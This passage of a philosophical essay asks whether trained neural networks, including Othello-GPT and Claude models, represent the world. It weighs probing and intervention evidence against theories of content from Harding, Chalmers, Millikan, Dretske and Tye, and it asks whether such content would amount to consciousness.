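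It is hard to alter the information about one property without disturbing the rest, because the same numbers carry information about many properties. An attempt to remove information about hats might also weaken the camera's response to eyes, and the door would then stay shut even though the camera never used the information about hats. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same results before and after the intervention. No one can check every property, so researchers can meet this requirement only approximately.

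To illustrate the test for misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, a language model, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it did so because it classified "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could change the model's internal activity so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the explanation is right, the model should become more likely to accept the sentence.

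*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that these conditions tie representation too closely to a particular task and to success in it. A mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success. For example, suppose a visitor arrives in dark sunglasses and a coat with two large buttons. The camera's eye unit responds to the buttons, and the door correctly opens. If the engineer corrected the unit's activity to indicate that no eyes were visible, the visitor might be locked out. Harding's test would miss this error, because it detects only errors whose correction improves the output.

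### Chalmers on information and use

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, finds that many theories of mental content rely on one or both of two kinds of principle. Information principles hold that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of evolution or training. Use principles hold that what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to. Chalmers thinks that information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition, and that use principles work better for those concepts but often leave more than one possible content.

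He leaves Harding's third condition off the list because he considers the possibility of error a test that a theory of content has to pass, not something that determines content. That seems right, but errors are still evidence. If eyes and dark patches nearly always occur together, cases where the camera mistakes coat buttons for eyes can help show which of the two it responds to.

Besides probes, which rely on information, Chalmers describes a method that relies almost entirely on use. Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then corrupted the activity for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris", and restored the original activity in one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. One middle layer turned out to be especially important. When researchers adjusted that layer so that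 the model produced "Rome", it also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method hasn't found a robust representation of the tower's location.

Neither principle requires a mind. Chalmers says that a thermostat plausibly represents the current temperature and has a goal temperature, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. So a network whose states satisfy both principles may still have no more than the kind of representations and goals he would grant a thermostat.

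### The Othello experiments

The best-known experiments to combine probes with interventions used Othello, a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "E3" and "F4". They gave it neither the rules nor a board. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

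The second version almost always predicted a legal move. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version only on games that didn't begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That version also almost always predicted a legal move.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only weight and add up the network's activity, did badly. Probes with an extra layer did very well on the trained network. Probes were wrong about a quarter of the squares even on a network with random weights, compared with 47% for calling every square empty. So a network that has learned nothing still carries some information about the board.

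In each intervention, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the network's activity until the probe classified its disc as the other colour. A disc's colour affects which moves are legal, so they compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included. Half of the 2,000 test positions could never arise in legal play, so the model couldn't have learned the answers for them from earlier games.

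| Test of the version trained on random games | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves among its top predictions | 0.01% | 93.29% before training |
| Errors of the best linear probe | 20.4% | 26.7% with random weights |
| Errors of the best nonlinear probe | 1.7% | 25.4% with random weights |
| Errors per position after changing a disc, reachable positions | 0.12 | 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same |
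| Errors per position after changing a disc, unreachable positions | 0.06 | 2.59 if the predictions had stayed the same |

The interventions are good evidence that later layers use the activity the probes identified. They also produce something very like misrepresentation. When a disc is white in the actual game but the activity has been altered to fit a black one, the model predicts moves that would be legal only if the disc were black. A consumer theorist can say that the altered state is false and that this explains why the model predicts illegal moves.

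Li and colleagues altered several layers in turn, because if they changed only one, the next layer could use unaltered activity from earlier moves to restore the disc's original colour.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model encodes in a simple way whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, but not whether it is black or white. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs by colour. When they trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy rose to 99.6%. They could then change a disc's encoded owner by adding a single set of numbers to each layer's activity, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

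Nanda and colleagues also found that the model's board state doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board does. When few squares are empty, a simpler method may be enough to find the legal moves. Changing the board state late in the game still changed the predictions, though, with only 0.11 errors per position. The model seems to have more than one way to reach its predictions. This complicates tests that remove information, since a network may use a state but have another method available when the state is missing.

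Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy by an unsupervised method and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board, so the original result was probably not a quirk of one network. This accuracy is evidence that the models' states carry information about the board, but finding out whether each model uses that information would take interventions.

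### Interventions on a current language model

A general language model deals with far more than 64 squares, and researchers can't train a probe for every fact it might carry. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) instead looked for activity in Anthropic's Claude models by its effects on what a model might go on to say.

For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the model's later activity, averaged over a thousand prompts:

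J = average of (change in final activity ÷ change in this layer's activity)

The researchers used J to calculate a direction in the layer's activity for every word in the model's vocabulary. More activity in that direction generally makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later. They can list the words whose directions are most active at any moment. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

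One intervention swaps the amounts of activity in two words' directions and leaves the rest unchanged. If the direction for "France" is active and the direction for "Japan" isn't, a model that uses this activity should, after the swap, answer questions about the country's capital or currency as if they concerned Japan. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent, and that activity of this kind affects performance in such tasks.

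The researchers also suppressed this whole class of activity. The model still produced fluent language and made many simple inferences, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. This suggests that some of the model's processes use the activity and many don't.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and directions for words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active in those situations. Suppressing that activity largely reversed the improvement. This is stronger evidence that the model uses what these states carry than an effect on its choice of words would be, because the training had not directly targeted the behaviour that changed.

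The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. It also selects activity for its effect on the model's words, so the finding that this activity affects what the model says is partly a result of how the activity was selected. Showing that the activity carries information about the world requires separate evidence, such as Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the method detects when a model has recognised a face in an image or identified a protein's function from its sequence.

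### Where is the consumer?

In a network that passes activity forward, the obvious consumers of a state are the layers that come after it. In the door camera's network, the layers after a middle state turn its activity into the number that opens the door. In most language models, every layer reads from a shared set of numbers and adds to it, so a state from an early layer can have many consumers further on.

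If training can supply functions, the later layers fit Millikan's account quite well. Training used the same loss to adjust the layers that produce a state and the layers that respond to it, so it adapted each to the other.

"The later layers" is still too vague an answer, because they receive information about hats as well as eyes. Landau and Keren argue that finding out what a model represents requires analysing which components interact with which. Interventions help by showing which outputs change. If removing the information about hats never affected anything the camera did, and nothing else compensated for the loss, we would have no reason to think that the information had a consumer.

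Butlin's separate mechanisms condition requires more than a consumer. The mechanism that responds to the signal must also be separate from the one that generates the behaviour. Whether the door camera meets this condition depends on what we count as the behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a high number, the condition isn't met, because the connections that respond to the eye unit help produce that number. If the behaviour is opening the door, the lock's motor is separate from those connections, particularly if a button inside the office also works it. The thermostat's furnace switch raised the same problem.

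The case is stronger for the language model. It can answer "Paris" to many questions that don't mention France, and it can use "France" to produce many words other than "Paris". So one mechanism may respond to "France" when someone asks about a capital, and another may generate the word "Paris". But the interventions on Claude don't show that these mechanisms are separate. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model has no obviously separable input processors, and the same weights might belong to both mechanisms.

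### Classifying images and choosing actions

The eye unit is also a simplification, since the door camera's information about eyes would probably be spread across many units. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) says that to represent a concept, part of a network must be active when the concept applies and must also play the concept's role in the network's predictions, so that removing the part removes the role. He concludes that single units often don't meet either condition very well.

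Even if we found all of them, an image classifier like the door camera would still use the information in a very limited way. Activity that correlates with eyes raises the number p, and a high p opens the door. We could describe the activity only as "raising p" and still predict nearly everything it does.

Suppose a delivery robot's network chooses whether to drive on, wait, turn or ring a bell, and one of its internal states occurs when the door ahead is closed. The robot then rings the bell if it has a parcel for the room behind the door, drives past if the parcel is for another room, and returns to its charger if its battery is low. An engineer now changes the state to match an open door, while the door stays closed. If the state represents whether the door is open, the robot with a parcel for that room should drive into the door, and the robot should behave as before in the other two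 cases. This hypothesis predicts the robot's behavior in all three cases, whereas "makes the robot ring" fits only the first. Similarly, a honeybee's response to a familiar scent leads to different flights depending on what the bee remembers.

The difference doesn't depend on whether a system's output counts as an action. Othello-GPT only assigns probabilities to moves, and nobody trained it to win. Yet changing the part of its activity that corresponds to one disc makes some moves more probable and others less so, in a pattern that depends on the rest of the board. It uses that activity much more flexibly than the door camera uses eyes. A robot does act, but its bump sensor might do nothing except stop its wheels.

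### What interventions leave open

An intervention doesn't always show which of several correlated properties a network is using. If the door stays shut when an engineer suppresses the activity associated with eyes, the later layers may have been using that activity as a sign of eyes, of dark patches or of a face. She could learn more by testing pictures that have some of these properties without the others, but she can only rule out alternatives she thinks of testing. An intervention can also create a pattern of activity that never occurs in normal operation, and the later layers' response to it may differ from what they usually do.

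Someone who agrees with Egan could accept every result and still see no need for content. The activity correlates with a disc's position, and changing the activity changes the predicted moves. Chalmers accepts that an explanation in terms of a network's algorithm may predict its behaviour better, but he thinks talk of representation is still worth having because it is easier to understand and can capture generalisations that the detailed explanation misses. The Othello results support him to some extent, since the short description "The model's state represents a black disc on E6" predicts many changes in the model's output. But Egan can reply, as she did to Shea, that we can describe the pattern as a correlation.

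Interventions don't show where the content comes from. Harding deliberately avoids that question by stipulating the task that a network performs, regardless of whose purposes the task serves. Suppressing the signal for eyes would keep the door shut with both the hand-written and the trained door camera. That would show that both versions use the signal, but not how the signal got its function.

Even identical networks could differ in whether they have content of their own, as two robots with the same wiring could on Dretske's view. An engineer could work out every weight of the trained camera's network by hand, without training anything, and type them into a second camera. Every probe and intervention would then give the same result on both cameras, even if only the first had content of its own.

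## Would content of its own make a device conscious?

According to representationalism, a popular theory of consciousness, a conscious experience is a certain kind of representation. In *Representationalism About Consciousness*, Pautz (2020) compares experience with belief, since both represent the world as being a certain way. Dretske and Michael Tye defend a strong version, on which what an experience is like consists entirely in the properties it represents things as having. When you see an orange pumpkin, for example, your experience represents something as orange and round.

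Hallucinations are one reason to accept this. Someone who hallucinates a pink rat is aware of pinkness and of a rat's shape, but there is no pink rat in the room and nothing pink in the person's brain. Dretske, in *Experience as Representation*, compares this with a radar screen that shows an aircraft approaching when there isn't one. An experience can similarly represent a pink rat without there being anything pink.

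The philosopher Kent Bach objected that some qualities, such as blurriness, belong to experience itself. If you take off your glasses, things look blurry, but they don't seem to have become fuzzy. Dretske replies that an out-of-focus photograph of a block of ice may look just like a sharp photograph of a wispy cloud. Only the photograph of the ice is blurry, because it shows sharp edges as fuzzy. He thinks blurriness in experience is also a matter of how things are represented. If Dretske is right, a device with the right kind of content would need nothing more to be conscious.

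But if all representations were experiences, the radar would be conscious, and it isn't. A thermostat's strip would feel warmth, and a colour photograph would experience orange. Dretske can't avoid this problem by denying that devices represent anything, because he thinks doorbells and fuel gauges do. So he and Tye have to say which representations are experiences.

### Systemic and acquired representation

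Part of Dretske's answer in *Naturalizing the Mind* is that experiences are natural representations, so their functions don't come from people. He also distinguishes systemic from acquired representation. In an animal, evolution built the systemic functions into the sensory systems, and learning during the animal's life produces the acquired ones. Dretske's "acquired" therefore excludes evolved functions, although nobody assigned those either.

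Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* quotes Dretske as identifying experiences with "states whose representational properties are systemic" and thoughts with states whose representational properties are acquired. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same experience as an adult looking from the same angle, but only the adult believes it is a tree.

Taken alone, that passage would imply that speedometers are conscious. Skokowski explains that the needle on an unmarked dial is a systemic representation of speed, and that adding numbers is like learning because it lets a driver use what the needle indicates. The needle has no experience because people gave the speedometer its function, so an experience has to be a representation that is both systemic and natural.

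Even that isn't enough. Evolution gave the early stage of vision that Egan discusses the job of detecting sharp changes in brightness, but we don't experience its output. Dretske therefore adds that a systemic state is an experience only if it can supply learned representations, such as beliefs. His theory has four conditions:

1. The state has the function of indicating some property.
2. Nobody assigned it that function.
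3. The function is built into the sensory system and doesn't come from learning.
4. The system can learn to form thoughts on the basis of the state.

The bimetallic strip in a thermostat meets the first condition and arguably the third, since its function is built in. It fails the second because an engineer assigned that function, and the fourth because a thermostat can't learn to think anything.

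### Which conditions would a trained network meet?

The image sensor in the trained door camera meets the first and third conditions. It responds to light before the network has learned anything, as an eye does. But people designed it to do this, so it fails the second condition.

The unit that training has tuned to eyes has the opposite problem. Nobody gave it the job of detecting eyes, so it meets the second condition, unless the engineer's choice of a score counts as assigning the job indirectly. But if training is a kind of learning, the unit fails the third condition, and its states are more like thoughts than experiences. On Dretske's theory, then, a trained network could come closer to believing that there is a face at the door than to seeing one, although most people would expect a machine to sense things before it could think about them.

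However, Dretske draws the line between the evolution of a species and the life of an individual, and the training of a network doesn't fit neatly on either side. Goldstein and Levinstein compare training to selection. If the engineer fixes the weights before she installs the camera, its eye detector is in place from the first day, much as a newborn animal's senses are. If the camera then kept learning at the door, its earlier training would correspond to evolution, and the eye detector might count as systemic.

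It is hard to argue that the door camera meets the fourth condition, however the condition is interpreted, because the camera uses information about eyes only to open a door. A robot that could use the same information to recognise people, remember them and decide whom to avoid would more plausibly meet it.

### Excluding the thermostat by what it does

Tye's theory excludes the thermostat without asking who made it. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, lists four features that, according to Tye, make a state's content conscious:

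- It is **poised**, meaning that it is in a position to affect beliefs or desires directly.
- It is **abstract**, meaning that no particular object is part of it.
- It is **non-conceptual**, meaning that the subject doesn't need the concepts we would use to describe it.
- It is **intentional**, meaning, among other things, that it can represent something that doesn't exist.

The strip's content is arguably abstract, since it concerns temperature and no particular room. It is arguably also nonconceptual, since it requires no concepts, and intentional, since it can represent warmth where there is none. But it isn't poised to affect beliefs or desires, because the strip affects only a heater. This assumes that McCarthy was wrong, or at least not speaking literally, when he ascribed beliefs and a goal to thermostats. If a thermostat really believed that the room was too cold, the strip's bend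 would affect that belief directly.

A strip would fail Tye's test even if it had evolved, while an engineered robot might pass if it had beliefs and desires. Dretske's fourth condition resembles Tye's requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* lists both philosophers among those who require a conscious state to be poised to affect decisions. So Dretske can exclude the thermostat without appealing to its origin, and he needs that appeal only to exclude machines that can think.

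Origin can matter on Tye's theory too, because it helps to determine what a state represents. In a 1998 passage that Peters quotes, Tye says that the content of an experience depends on what the state tracks in normal conditions. For a designed system, he says, these are the conditions it was designed for. Suppose engineers build two identical robots, one to work under yellow lamps and the other in daylight. White paper under the lamps puts the first robot in the same state that yellow paper in daylight produces in the second. If both robots look at a lemon in daylight and enter this state, it represents white in the first and yellow in the second. If they are conscious, the lemon would look white to the first and yellow to the second, although the robots are physically the same.

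### Two identical bodies with different origins

For Dretske, a difference in origin can determine whether something has any experience at all. McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, discusses Dretske's example of a parasite that attaches itself to a host only if the host's surface is almost exactly 18 °C. According to Dretske, anyone who understands what it is to be 18 °C already knows what the host feels like to the parasite.

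McIntyre objects that people know how warmth feels without knowing what temperature is, and that the same water can feel cool to one hand and warm to the other. Dretske could reply that the two hands represent the water as having different temperatures, and that at least one of these representations is wrong. But McIntyre's example makes it doubtful that someone who had never felt warmth could learn what it is like from a physics book. If they couldn't, knowing exactly what a thermostat represents wouldn't tell us what, if anything, it feels.

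Suppose a laboratory builds an exact copy of the parasite, which reacts to heat in the same way, and uses it to find water pipes at 18 °C. On Dretske's theory, the parasite can experience its host's temperature, but the copy experiences nothing because its makers gave it its function. A parasite may be too simple to meet the fourth condition, but the same problem arises for a laboratory copy of a dog. The copied dog's sense organs have functions, unlike those of an accidental duplicate, but the laboratory assigned those functions.

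In a passage that McIntyre quotes, Dretske accepts that two heads could be "physically indistinguishable" even though only one is the seat of thought and experience. He denies that this conflicts with materialism. Two photographs of identical twins may be indistinguishable as pieces of paper, yet each is a picture of a different person, because who is pictured depends on the photograph's relation to something outside it.

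The comparison with photography shows that a materialist can accept the result, but it isn't a reason to think experience works the same way. Which twin a photograph shows makes no difference to the paper it is printed on. But whether a dog is in pain seems to be a fact about the dog as it is now.

Dretske also argues that we can't rule out such differences by looking inward. As Skokowski explains Dretske's view, you need the concept of red to become aware that you are having an experience of red, and what a concept is about depends on its history. A laboratory copy of a person might sincerely say "This looks red to me", but on this view that wouldn't show that it was having the experience we have.

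*Fred Dretske, Naturalizing the Mind* (1997), a critical notice of the book, raises the possibility that the reviewer is himself an artifact, whose representations would presumably depend on the intentions of whoever made him. Suppose a woman who has had toothache learns that a laboratory assembled her as an adult last year. On Dretske's theory, she should conclude that she has never been in pain, but it would be more reasonable for her to conclude that the theory is false.

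Peters argues that similar cases must have occurred in nature. Suppose a mutation gives an animal a new inner state that occurs when a predator is near and makes the animal flee. Its offspring inherit the state and flee too. If content requires a history of selection, the state has content in the offspring but not in the parent. So if experience first arose like this, the offspring were conscious and the parent wasn't, although they behaved alike. Peters concludes that, on this view, being conscious makes no difference to behaviour. But it clearly does, since pain makes you pull your hand away from a hot plate.

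Dretske could answer with his distinction between triggering and structuring causes. The content of the offspring's state helps to explain why that state is connected to fleeing, because the parent was in the same kind of state when predators were near, and fleeing saved its life. But although this makes pain part of the explanation of why people's hands generally move away from hot things, it doesn't make the pain you feel now the cause of your hand moving now.

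### The ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Real experiments also test the appeal to evolution. In *Monsters Among Us*, Schroeder describes research in which surgeons redirected the optic nerves of infant ferrets to a part of the brain that normally relays sound. The auditory cortex then developed much of the organisation of a visual cortex, and the animals behaved as though they could see, though poorly. Schroeder argues that because the auditory cortex evolved to respond to sounds, its states should still represent sounds on a purely evolutionary theory, but the ferrets appeared to be seeing.

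Millikan could say that evolution gave the cortex a more general job, as it gave the chameleon's skin the job of matching whatever is underneath. Schroeder replies that this doesn't remove the more specific job of responding to sounds, which explains why ferrets have an auditory cortex. The ability to adapt to such drastic surgery also gave the ferrets' ancestors no advantage, since they never underwent it.

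A better reply for Dretske is that the ferrets' eyes still have the evolved function of providing information about light, wherever their signals go. Schroeder also considers letting learning supply the functions, though he warns that theories based on learning will run into similar trouble over shorter periods. Relying on learning would be a small change to a theory of thought, but Dretske uses the difference between evolved and learned functions to distinguish experience from thought. If a ferret can see because of functions its brain acquired after birth, we can no longer deny that a network's states are experiences on the grounds that they got their functions from training.

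### Explaining experience by content, and content by experience

Pautz explains that representationalism makes the question of how a brain produces experience part of the question of how it represents the world. This helps only if we can explain representation without assuming consciousness. Dretske does this by appealing to functions, and Tye by appealing to what states track in normal conditions.

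Other philosophers think that original content comes from consciousness. *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content* supports this with the example of a brain that is physically identical to the author's but cut off from the outside world. Its experiences would still seem to be about an outside world, just as his are. On this view, content depends on experience, so it can't explain why something has experiences.

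Combining the two explanations would be circular. To find out whether the door camera was conscious, someone would first have to know whether its states had original content, but to find that out, they would have to know whether it was conscious. They could avoid the circle by saying that experience and original content are the same thing and that neither explains the other, but they would then need some other way to tell whether the camera had either.
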